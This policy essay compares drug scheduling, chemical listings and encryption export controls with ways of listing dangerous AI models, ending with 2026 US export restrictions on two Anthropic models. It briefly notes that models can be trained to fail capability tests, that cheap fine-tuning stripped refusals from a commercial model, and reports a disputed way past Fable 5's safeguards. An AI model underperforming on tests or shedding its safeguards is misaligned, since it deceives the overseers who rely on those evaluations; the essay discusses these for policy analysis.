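The case of brorphine, an earlier orphine, shows that listing one substance can reduce its spread. The Commission listed it in 2022, and the number of countries reporting it fell from four in 2021 to one in 2023, according to UNODC's *Emerging analogues of brorphine* (2025). Countries have since reported eleven related substances, nine of them in 2024 and 2025. CFSRE's *Emerging global synthetic opioid threats* suggests that the controls on brorphine accelerated this diversification.

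The substitutes can also be more dangerous than the drugs they replace. At the Commission's 2024 discussion, the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the treaties, warned that scheduling may unintentionally encourage criminals to make more potent drugs. Cychlorphine is about ten times as potent as fentanyl in laboratory tests, and by May 2026 laboratories had found it in 78 fatal overdoses, according to UNODC's *The emerging threat of cychlorphine* (2026). It was on the WHO committee's agenda for October 2026, so the Commission could list it in March 2027 at the earliest, almost three years after its first detection.

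Lawful manufacturers also replace listed chemicals with similar unlisted ones. After PFOS, a chemical used in fire-fighting foam, was listed under the Stockholm Convention, some switched to a close fluorinated relative called PFHxS. PFHxS lasts in the environment and builds up in people much as PFOS does. Norway nominated it for listing in 2017, and the conference listed it in 2022.

The drafters of the PFHxS entry had learned from this and also covered related compounds, meaning substances that contain a particular fragment of the molecule and can break down into PFHxS. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the ban by selling a precursor that later turns into PFHxS.

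### Class definitions

Listing substances one by one requires somebody to produce evidence about each of them. GAO reported that some federal officials think this makes misclassification less likely. A class definition, like the broad Novichok entries, covers variants in advance but lacks that safeguard.

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) issued a temporary class ban on fentanyl-related substances in February 2018. It covers any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five types of change to the molecule, unless another entry already controls it. The ban was meant to last two years, but Congress kept extending it, and it had been in force for more than seven years when the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) made it permanent in July 2025.

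DEA could not easily have made the ban permanent on its own. The class contains thousands of chemicals, and the usual procedure requires findings about each one. Health officials told Congress this was not feasible. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes the class ban, estimates in *When it comes to fentanyl-related substances, testing—not classwide scheduling—could save lives* that the class has about 4,800 possible members. Law enforcement had encountered roughly 44 of them.

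GAO's evaluation found that, after the class ban, there were fewer encounters with fentanyl analogues that DEA had not listed individually, but it did not determine why. Law enforcement officials credited the ban with removing the incentive to invent new variants. Sentencing figures are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* counts two people sentenced for trafficking in substances from the class in fiscal year 2019 and one in 2020. Sentences for trafficking fentanyl itself rose from 1,023 in 2020 to 3,639 in 2024, so traffickers may have had little need for variants.

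The class almost certainly includes some harmless substances, and possibly some useful ones. Civil rights groups told GAO that people could go to prison over a substance that does nothing. Researchers could also miss a good medicine because it is hard to study. DEA had approved all 28 researchers who applied to work on the class, but researchers complained about how long approval took. The 2025 law speeds up registration for some government-funded and federally approved research.

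The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) explains that the Act provides no quick way to remove a substance that turns out to be harmless, although several rival bills would have done so. The omission matters because a class ban reverses the burden of proof. The government no longer has to show that each substance is dangerous, as it does when listing them one by one. Instead, someone has to show that a substance isn't dangerous, and few people have a reason to pay for that.

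Class definitions also take time to write and need regular revision. The UK's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD) recommended one for nitazenes in July 2022, and it took effect in January 2025 after the council had revised its draft several times to cover further variants. In April 2026 the council proposed two definitions for orphines after finding that a German one missed a group of potent related compounds, including one already on sale online (ACMD, 2026). It also had to avoid covering antipsychotic medicines with similar structures.

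### Similarity tests and bans by effect

The US has had a broader rule since 1986, the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act (the Analogue Act). It lets courts treat an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if it is similar enough to a listed one and the seller intends people to consume it. In principle, the law covers a new variant on the day a chemist invents it, without anyone having to update a list.

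In practice, courts decide whether a substance is covered. GAO notes that prosecutors must prove several elements in each case, including some about the chemical's structure and its effect on the mind. A verdict about a substance in one trial does not settle its status in the next. DEA considers this approach less effective than listing.

Chemists have no agreed measure of how similar two molecules are. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado found the federal Analogue Act too vague to apply to the drug in that case, partly because the experts could not agree on a method for comparing structures. Most other courts have upheld the Act. But in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must also prove the defendant knew either that the substance was controlled or which features made it an analogue. This requirement protects people who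 could not have known they were breaking the law, but it also makes convictions harder.

The UK went further with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which bans the supply of any substance that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. That definition would cover coffee and beer, so the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food, medicines and drugs that other laws already control.

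The Home Office's 2018 review found that the Act had largely ended open sales in shops and that fewer adults were using the drugs. But new substances kept appearing, and the review also found that street dealers had taken over part of the trade and that use remained high among homeless people and prisoners.

The courts had to decide what the ban covered. In 2017 two trials over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed because the gas is also a medicine and so seemed to be exempt. The Court of Appeal later held that it is not exempt when people sell it for recreational use. Government advisers had concluded that poppers fell outside the Act because they affect the brain only indirectly, by widening the blood vessels, but in 2018 the Court of Appeal ruled that indirect effects count.

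The orphines are a better test of whether such a ban can replace a list, and it seems that it cannot. In its 2026 advice, the ACMD said that the Act already covers them, but it still urged the government to name seven orphines and adopt both class definitions as a matter of urgency, after more than 15 deaths in England in about a year. Naming a drug allows heavier penalties and makes possession a crime, which the 2016 Act does only in prisons and other places of custody.

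The two systems can also interfere with each other. ACMD considered a temporary order that would have put the seven drugs under the older drugs law while the full listing went ahead. But the 2016 Act does not apply to drugs under the older law, and the temporary order would not have covered possession. While the order was in force, possession alone would not have been an offence under either law, even in prison.

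### Modified and derived AI models

Altering an AI model is cheaper and more predictable than inventing a nitazene, which takes a chemist and some luck because a small change can make a molecule useless. Renaming a model is free. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model by training it further on new data, and the result keeps most of the original's abilities. They can also merge it with another model by combining the two sets of weights. Distillation doesn't require the weights, because the developer trains a new model on the original's answers.

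British regulators had no record of clinical trials or licence applications for the orphine opioids, so an over-broad definition of that class would disrupt little lawful work. An over-broad entry for an AI model could affect thousands of lawful businesses, because most people who modify models have ordinary reasons for doing so. Alibaba said in 2025 that developers had built more than 100,000 models on Qwen, its family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

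Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model called Corvid, and testers find that it can break into company networks without human help. A treaty's review committee might consider three ways of drafting the entry:

| Draft entry | What escapes | What it catches wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| "Corvid" | Renamed, fine-tuned and merged copies, and any rival with the same ability | A later version of Corvid with the hacking ability removed |
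| "Corvid and any model derived from it by fine-tuning, merging or distillation" | Rivals with a separate origin, and copies whose makers hide where they came from | A translation tool built on Corvid that cannot hack anything |
| "Any model that breaks into six of ten test networks without human help" | Untested models, models trained to fail the test, and models that pass only after more training or with better tools | Products that companies use to find weaknesses in their own networks |

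Naming the model is the quickest option, and an American export order in 2026 named two. Officials could add a digital fingerprint of the weights file, which would identify an exact copy under any name. But changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint, so fingerprinting would stop only people who weren't trying to evade it.

An entry based on descent defines a class by ancestry instead of chemical structure, but a model's ancestry can be ambiguous. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released several smaller models made by training Qwen models and Meta's Llama models on answers from its own R1 model. Their weights descend from Qwen or Llama, while much of their reasoning ability comes from R1. The drafters would have to decide which parent counts. If both do, listing Qwen, Llama or R1 would cover some of these models.

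Distillation also has no natural cut-off. Corvid's answers would soon spread across the web, and other developers would train on them unintentionally. If any amount of such training counted, the entry might eventually cover most new models. Counting only deliberate copying would require proof of intent, the difficulty that *McFadden* created for American prosecutors.

It can be hard to prove that one model was derived from another, even when only the weights are at issue. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro model was derived from a Qwen model, based on statistical patterns in its weights. Huawei denied it. Both models were open-weight, so outsiders could at least check the claim. With a closed model, inspectors would need access to the weights or to the developer's training records.

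The capability entry is closest to the British ban by effect. It sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which extra restrictions apply. It is the only one of the three entries that would cover a rival model trained from scratch. A 2019 bill in Congress proposed a similar rule for opioids, which would have controlled every drug that activates a particular receptor in the body. That class includes fentanyls and nitazenes, but it also includes morphine.

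A laboratory can reliably measure whether a chemical activates a receptor. AI tests are less reliable because a developer could train a model to do badly on them, and because results change with the tools and instructions that testers provide. A model may also refuse to perform a dangerous task that it is able to do. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on just ten examples, at a cost of under 20 cents, could remove such refusals from a commercial OpenAI model. Tests of open-weight models should therefore cover what the models can do after cheap modification. The PFHxS entry similarly covers the chemical's precursors.

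The drafts work better together, much as ACMD wanted named orphines and class definitions on top of a general ban. The committee could name Corvid at once as an interim control. The full entry could then presume that any model derived from Corvid is dangerous until an independent test shows it falls below the threshold, and apply the same threshold to rival models. The translation tool would be lawful once its maker had shown that it falls below the threshold.

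The weakness is the cost of proving that a modified model is harmless. A large company can pay for a test, but a student who fine-tuned Corvid over a weekend probably can't, and would either delete the model or ignore the rule. The committee would need to offer cheap testing or exempt kinds of modification it had already found harmless. Otherwise harmless models would stay on the list, as harmless relatives of fentanyl do in the United States.

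## How encryption came off export control lists

Encryption is the best-known case of decontrol, having largely come off export control lists, whereas harmless relatives of fentanyl remain on the American drug schedules. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and required a license to export it. By 2002 companies could sell it in most of the world, though security officials still worried that criminals and hostile governments would use it.

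### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of countries that export arms and advanced technology, maintains the international control list for encryption. It has 42 members and dates from 1996, when it succeeded the Cold War committee CoCom, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023). Members keep one list of weapons and another of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that an Experts Group works on the lists and a plenary of all members, usually held each December, decides by consensus.

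A company needs a government licence to export a listed item, but listing does not ban the export. The arrangement is not a treaty, so each member applies the list through its own law and at its own discretion. Two members can treat the same sale differently, and a new entry does not bind a company until the company's government adopts it.

### Key lengths and free software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In a well-designed system, each extra bit in the key doubles the work of guessing it, so a 56-bit key is about 65,000 times harder to break than a 40-bit one. American officials used key length to separate civilian products from military ones, much as they might classify guns by calibre. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, argue that this never worked well, because a bank needs the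 same protection for a billion-dollar transfer as a general does for a secret message. (Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from freer exports.)

The limits rose in steps:

| Date | What American companies could export with little or no licensing |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Products with approved algorithms and keys of up to 40 bits |
| Late 1996 | 56-bit products, if the maker promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys |
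| September 1998 | 56-bit products without that promise |
| January 2000 | Products of any key length, to most non-government buyers, after a technical review |
| June 2002 | Mass-market products of any key length, to almost any buyer, after a 30-day review |

The early limits on key length were low even for their time. In 1992 a personal computer could break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about a month. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, broke a message encrypted with a 56-bit key in less than three days, using a machine that cost under $250,000. The government allowed exports of 56-bit products two months later, when customers already wanted 128-bit encryption.

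Wassenaar's members revised their own entry on encryption in December 1998. The German government (1998) announced that they had loosened the controls. The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees technical standards for the internet, deplored the decision in its *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998) because it further limited the availability of encryption software. The revision loosened some controls and tightened others. The old entry covered encryption of any strength, but a general exemption freed mass-market software whatever its key length. The new entry freed all products with keys of up to 56 bits and ended the exemption for mass-market software above 64 bits.

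Members reportedly also agreed that the 64-bit limit would lapse after two years unless they unanimously renewed it. Consensus normally lets one state keep a control in place by blocking its removal, but under a sunset clause like this, one state can end the control by refusing to renew it. About two years later members dropped the limit, which effectively took mass-market encryption off the dual-use list, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002).

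Some American controls remained. Companies still could not sell freely to seven states that the United States accused of supporting terrorism, and they needed licences to sell network infrastructure to many foreign governments. The *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) also lists licence requirements for code-breaking tools and for products with an open interface that let customers add their own encryption. Anyone could publish encryption source code online after notifying the government. American rules later treated published AI model weights even more leniently.

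### Why the controls fell

There are four common explanations for why encryption came off export control lists: foreign companies sold equivalent products, American companies were losing business, courts threatened to strike the rules down, and the software spread anyway.

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries, at least 167 of them with strong algorithms, and judged their average quality comparable to that of American products. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned for decontrol, paid for part of the survey. An earlier government study had also suggested that some foreign products were weaker than labelled. But an earlier survey had already found 656 foreign products by December 1997, so their availability alone does not explain why the government gave way in 1999.

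American law on dual-use exports provided for lifting controls when comparable goods were available abroad. When President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the dual-use list in November 1996, he exempted it from these provisions. In his order, quoted in the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), he said that encryption exports could do harm even if foreigners sold the same products, and that officials could not debate this publicly without revealing secrets.

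Commercial pressure fits the timing better. Online commerce was growing quickly, and banks wanted strong encryption. Hoffman and colleagues cite an advisory committee's account of Brokat, a German company that won half of the European internet banking market after offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. Congress took up the industry's complaint, and by 1999 five House committees had reported versions of a bill to free most encryption exports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the versions from the armed services and intelligence committees were much more restrictive. The administration announced its policy change before the full House could vote. Diffie and Landau add that Vice President Gore needed Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign, and that the armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial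 software with good built-in security.

The lawsuits helped, but they did not settle whether there is a free-speech right to publish encryption code. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption algorithm as a graduate student at Berkeley, claimed the right to publish its code online. He won in federal district court and, in May 1999, in the Ninth Circuit appeals court. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government used its new rules to have the case declared moot. Other courts disagreed about whether source code was mainly expression or mainly a working tool. The Supreme Court never ruled on the question, though the government had reason to fear that it would.

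The US government lost control of the knowledge behind encryption early. Academics published the main ideas in the 1970s, and in the early 1990s a programmer named Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP, an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export limit. A grand jury investigated him for more than a year before dropping the case. MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government did not challenge it.

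Controls on commercial products worked for much longer. Selling one version at home and a weaker one abroad was expensive, so many companies left strong encryption out of their products altogether. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, think it succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Open-source software then weakened the policy, because foreign programmers could add encryption to a program whose code they already had.

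Commercial pressure was probably the immediate cause of decontrol. The availability of encryption abroad made the industry's argument credible, and the spread of free software made the remaining controls look pointless. Officials could accept these arguments without concluding that encryption was harmless. In 1996 a National Research Council panel had offered a different argument, finding that the benefits of wider use outweighed the disadvantages.

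### An entry that took four years to correct

Wassenaar's members found it much harder to narrow their 2013 entry on intrusion software. In *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, Hinck (2018) traces the entry to the Arab Spring, when activists discovered that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with Western software. Britain and France proposed controls on such software. The agreed definition covered software that evades monitoring or defeats protective measures, and then either extracts data or changes how a program runs so that it follows outside instructions.

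The drafters left intrusion software itself uncontrolled, apparently so that researchers could keep exchanging samples of malicious code. They controlled the products used to create, operate or deliver such software, and the technology for developing it. But defenders need much of the same technology. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a short program to prove that an attacker could exploit it, then sends the program to the software's maker, who may be in another country.

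In May 2015 the US Commerce Department made the problem worse by proposing to require licences for exporting commercial penetration-testing products, which test a network by attacking it. Researchers might also have needed a licence to send an exploit abroad, or even to share it with a foreign national. Symantec, FireEye and other security companies complained that the underlying definition covered ordinary protective products, because these also modify a system's code.

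The department withdrew its proposal. In December 2016 American negotiators failed to persuade the other members to narrow the entry, but they succeeded a year later. The new text exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. It also changed a broad reference to software that communicates with intrusion software to one about "command and control". Hinck thought it was still unclear whether the new wording protected legitimate tools used for other purposes.

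The correction therefore took four years. The United States did not publish its own rule until October 2021, and the rule took effect in March 2022 after a postponement. The US government had used its national discretion not to apply the original wording, which limited the damage there. The European Union had added that wording to its own list by 2015. A sunset clause like the one on 64-bit encryption would have forced members to revisit the entry without anyone first having to persuade every government that it was wrong.

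### Russia and the controls outside the arrangement

Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it can block any new entry, including one meant to keep technology from its own armed forces. Other members have had reason to want such entries since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Members negotiate in private, so it is hard to tell which proposals Russia has blocked. But they have still agreed on modest revisions. Hamamoto, in *Wassenaar Arrangement Under Strain*, a column on a Japanese company's website, attributes the slow updates more generally to the difficulty of getting 42 governments to agree once a year.

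Several governments now control items without waiting for the arrangement to list them. In September 2024 the United States imposed controls on quantum computers, advanced chip-making equipment and some other items that the arrangement had not listed. Exporters can send many of these items without a licence to countries that have adopted equivalent controls, which rewards governments for adopting them. Britain, Japan and others have introduced similar controls, and in 2025 the European Union added its own "500 series" of items to its list.

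These governments keep their own export control laws but coordinate which items those laws cover. They can move faster because they leave out states likely to object, and losing Russia's agreement matters little when Russia is one of the intended targets. But a smaller group controls fewer suppliers. China has never been a member of Wassenaar, so neither Wassenaar nor the smaller group binds it.

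### Other routes off a list

Some lists have a threshold that officials can raise. The United States long controlled computers by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. The limit for civilian sales to a group of countries that included China and Russia rose from 7,000 in 1996 to 190,000 by 2002. Ordinary machines had become so fast that the old limit would have caught products with no special military value. In 2000 the audit office GAO pointed out that buyers could also get around the limit by linking several permitted machines to match the power of a forbidden one. A limit on training compute would need similar revisions, for much the same reasons.

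American law also allowed exporters to ask for a foreign-availability finding. To get one, they had to show that buyers could get a comparable product elsewhere, in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. In 1989 Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher used such a finding to allow sales of a common class of desktop computer to the Soviet bloc, over the Defense Department's objections. This procedure is the closest existing model for removing an AI capability from a control list because others already have it, but the 1996 encryption order shows how easily a government can set the test aside.

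Members of CITES can relax a listing by the same kind of vote that imposes one. In 1987 they moved some populations of vicuña, a South American relative of the llama, from Appendix I to Appendix II so that local people could sell wool shorn from live animals. Their criteria require a species in Appendix I to spend time in Appendix II, with its trade monitored, before members remove it altogether. This rule protects against mistakes, but full decontrol takes years as a result.

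The drug treaties have tiers too. In 2020, a measure that passed by two votes took cannabis out of Schedule IV of the 1961 convention, the group with the strictest controls. The World Health Organization had recommended the change after its first full review of cannabis, which had been under the convention from the start, nearly sixty years earlier. The change was small, because cannabis stayed in Schedule I and governments must still limit it to medical and scientific use.

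Members of the Stockholm Convention appear never to have removed a chemical from its lists. The closest they have come is adding exemptions, such as the one for aircraft sealants after they banned UV-328. Permanent listing may be right for substances that last for decades in soil and body fat, but it is a poor guide to AI, where a capability that looks alarming one year may be ordinary the next.

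### When an AI capability is too widespread to control

A control should be judged by whether it still changes what a dangerous buyer can get. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report published in August, models each actor as comparing the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once somebody has demonstrated the capability, better hardware and algorithms reduce that cost, so more actors find it worth acquiring. Enforcement gets more expensive as the gap widens between the number of actors who want the capability and the number the authorities are willing to allow. A control can therefore weaken without any change in policy.

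In this model, export controls delay actors who were close to buying, because they raise the cost. If a control multiplies an actor's cost by *k*, and the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, the delay is roughly log *k* / log *r* years.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) provide a possible value for *r*. They estimated in September, for the research group Epoch AI, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 13 each year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports a slower decline, by a factor of five to ten each year.

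| Yearly fall in cost | Delay from a control that makes acquisition ten times as expensive |
|---|---|
| 5-fold | About 17 months |
| 13-fold | About 11 months |
| 75-fold | About 6 months |

The last row is Roodman and Bye's figure for a level of performance that AI has just reached. Two years after AI reaches a level, the decline has slowed to 4.7-fold. If dangerous capabilities follow the same pattern, a control would weaken fastest just after a capability appears, when a committee would still be collecting evidence about it.

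These delays are illustrative, because Epoch AI measured the price of using a model, not of acquiring one. A company can sell answers cheaply while still refusing some customers and monitoring the rest, but it loses that power when somebody releases an open-weight model with the same ability. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. That comparison relied on tests of knowledge and users' preferences, so the gap may be larger for long tasks such as breaking into a network. The best open-weight models overall are still some months behind the frontier, which is a short lead for a treaty. A 2026 opinion article in Lawfare describes Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi as at or near the frontier, though "near" is more accurate, and concludes that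 denying rivals access will fail.

A sensible time to review an entry would be when a model with the listed capability is free to download and runs on hardware anyone can buy. After that, restricting other developers does little to stop a determined attacker, who can use the free model. The restriction still burdens law-abiding companies and may keep useful tools from defenders, as the intrusion software entry threatened to do.

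### Controls on use and on scarce materials

Wide availability is a weaker argument for decontrol when a capability is dangerous regardless of who else has it. A fast computer gave an army an advantage mainly because its rivals had slower ones, so it made sense to raise the export limit as everyone caught up. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is no less dangerous because many people have it. Raising the limit because such models were widespread would relax the rules as the number of possible attackers grew. Encryption also protected the people who used it, while step-by-step help with a pathogen has no obvious comparable public benefit.

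Sytsma proposes using the delay that controls provide to secure the other supplies an attacker needs. For a biological weapon, this could mean requiring companies that make custom DNA to screen their orders. Those supplies may remain scarce after the models have become common. Governments can also punish harmful uses directly, whichever model the offender used.

After January 2000, American officials regulating encryption exports paid less attention to key length and more to the buyer and the product's purpose. They still controlled sales to foreign governments and code-breaking tools, but let the public have strong encryption. An AI list could similarly drop a capability from its rules for developers once it is widespread, and add controls on a laboratory supply or a type of customer.

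This works less well for hacking. An attacker with a capable model needs little more than a computer and an internet connection, and no government can ration those. Defenders would have to use the time a control provides to find and fix software flaws before the capability spreads, and they need access to the listed models to do so.

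## American export controls on AI model weights and on two named models

The United States has placed AI models under export control twice, both times without going through the Wassenaar Arrangement or any other international body. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created a control category for the weights of the most powerful models, with written criteria and four months' notice, but dropped it before anyone had to comply. In June 2026 it sent one company a letter about two models, and both became unavailable to all users within hours.

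### Category 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, added entry 4E091 to the American dual-use list in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The entry covered the weights of any AI model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies would need a licence to send such weights abroad, and BIS would normally refuse one. The main exception let companies based in 18 partner countries, including Japan and Britain, receive the weights without a licence if they met security conditions.

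BIS used training compute as a proxy for a model's ability and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because weaker models were already stored all over the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved little. Officials from the defence, energy and state departments and the intelligence agencies had studied the question for about a year, but all the reviewers worked for the US government.

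The entry did not cover published weights. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold, and judged that for the time being the benefits of open models to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks. Oddly, this meant an American developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to one laboratory in Brazil, but not to post them publicly online.

The drafters also exempted fine-tuned open-weight models from the entry unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of a separate, adjustable figure, whichever was higher. If more than ten percent of a model's training used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. A company therefore could not get under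 the threshold through distillation, that is, by training a small model on a large closed model's answers.

### A threshold that could only rise

A second note to the entry would have decontrolled closed models automatically as open-weight models improved. It exempted any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need, using the best published methods, to match the most capable open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that model would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, closed models trained with fewer would be exempt, even though the entry's heading still gave 10²⁶. Under the note, the figure was not to fall as algorithms improved, so the threshold could only rise. In *The Parting Blow*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff described the scale as floating upwards.

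BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. Removing a model from the controls required no committee vote or company petition, whereas Wassenaar's members took four years to narrow their entry on intrusion software. Exporters could classify their own models, with guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

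BIS described the note as an exemption for closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the legal text compares the number of operations used to train the models, not their abilities. A company with better unpublished methods could therefore have built a stronger model with less compute and exported it freely. This was a realistic prospect, since BIS itself observed that closed developers were getting more ability from the same compute through proprietary advances. The note also let whoever published the strongest weights, which could have been a Chinese company, determine when closed models were decontrolled.

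Nobody found out how well the rule worked. It took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Trump returned to office, and exporters had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May BIS announced it would rescind the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation". It told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). More than a year later, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described the rule as under a "non-enforcement policy", which suggests that BIS had not finished rescinding it.

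### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). The controls on them lasted 18 days:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requires a licence before any foreign national can have access to either model. Anthropic disables both for everyone. |
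| 26 June | Lutnick lifts the requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stays restricted. |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the requirement on both models. |

The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so American customers lost access too. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprinted a Bloomberg report.

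He cited two legal powers. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call the resulting notice an "is informed" letter. BIS had often sent such letters to stop particular chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national.

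The government and Anthropic disagree about what prompted the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the administration's version, which came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. In his account, a trusted partner (reportedly Amazon) had shown officials a way past Fable 5's safeguards that Sacks said could make a cyber weapon work. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

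Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The statement does not mention a request to fix or withdraw the model.

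Both accounts come from parties with a lot at stake, and outsiders had no published evaluation to check them against. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so some observers suspected retaliation. If the government's concern was sound, evidence reviewed by an independent body would have helped its case.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what criteria he had used, whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the interim-control provision requires.

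Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered part of this at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". There had been no interagency review, and he said none was required because "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the state, defence and energy departments. This explains the practice for such letters, but it is less clear that it settles the members' question about interim controls, which rest on a separate provision.

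### Is using a model remotely an export?

American law treats some disclosures as exports even when nothing leaves the country. A company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is deemed to have exported it to that person's home country. Giving a foreign employee the weights of a controlled model would probably count as an export. But nearly everyone the letter affected had only sent requests to Anthropic's servers and received answers, without ever seeing the weights.

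BIS's own record is the best evidence that remote use of a model is not an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent the letter. Even the 2025 rule on model weights placed no new restrictions on remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

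The government might argue that giving someone access to Fable 5's answers transfers the technology, because the answers can be used to distill the model. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of distilling its models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that the regulations don't count giving ordinary finished software to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

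Rozenshtein raises an argument that seems stronger. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and those items include some tools for cyberattacks. If a model writes working attack code for someone abroad, that information has crossed a border, even if the user never had the model. However, this supports controlling dangerous answers, and most answers are harmless. To justify cutting off all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones, which is the factual point in dispute. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

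The department's critics appear to have the better case on the rules as they stood. A court may never rule on the question, because Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Daniel Bernstein's encryption case became moot in much the same way.

Treaty drafters could avoid the argument by stating whether an entry covers possession of the weights, remote use or both. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". A list confined to weights would therefore not cover most everyday use of closed models.

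### Control within days

Lutnick acted three days after the models came out, while the treaties in earlier sections took between eight months and several years to list something. If Fable 5 was as dangerous as Sacks said, a committee that reported a year later would have been useless. Anthropic also accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it objected to the lack of a transparent process with clear technical grounds.

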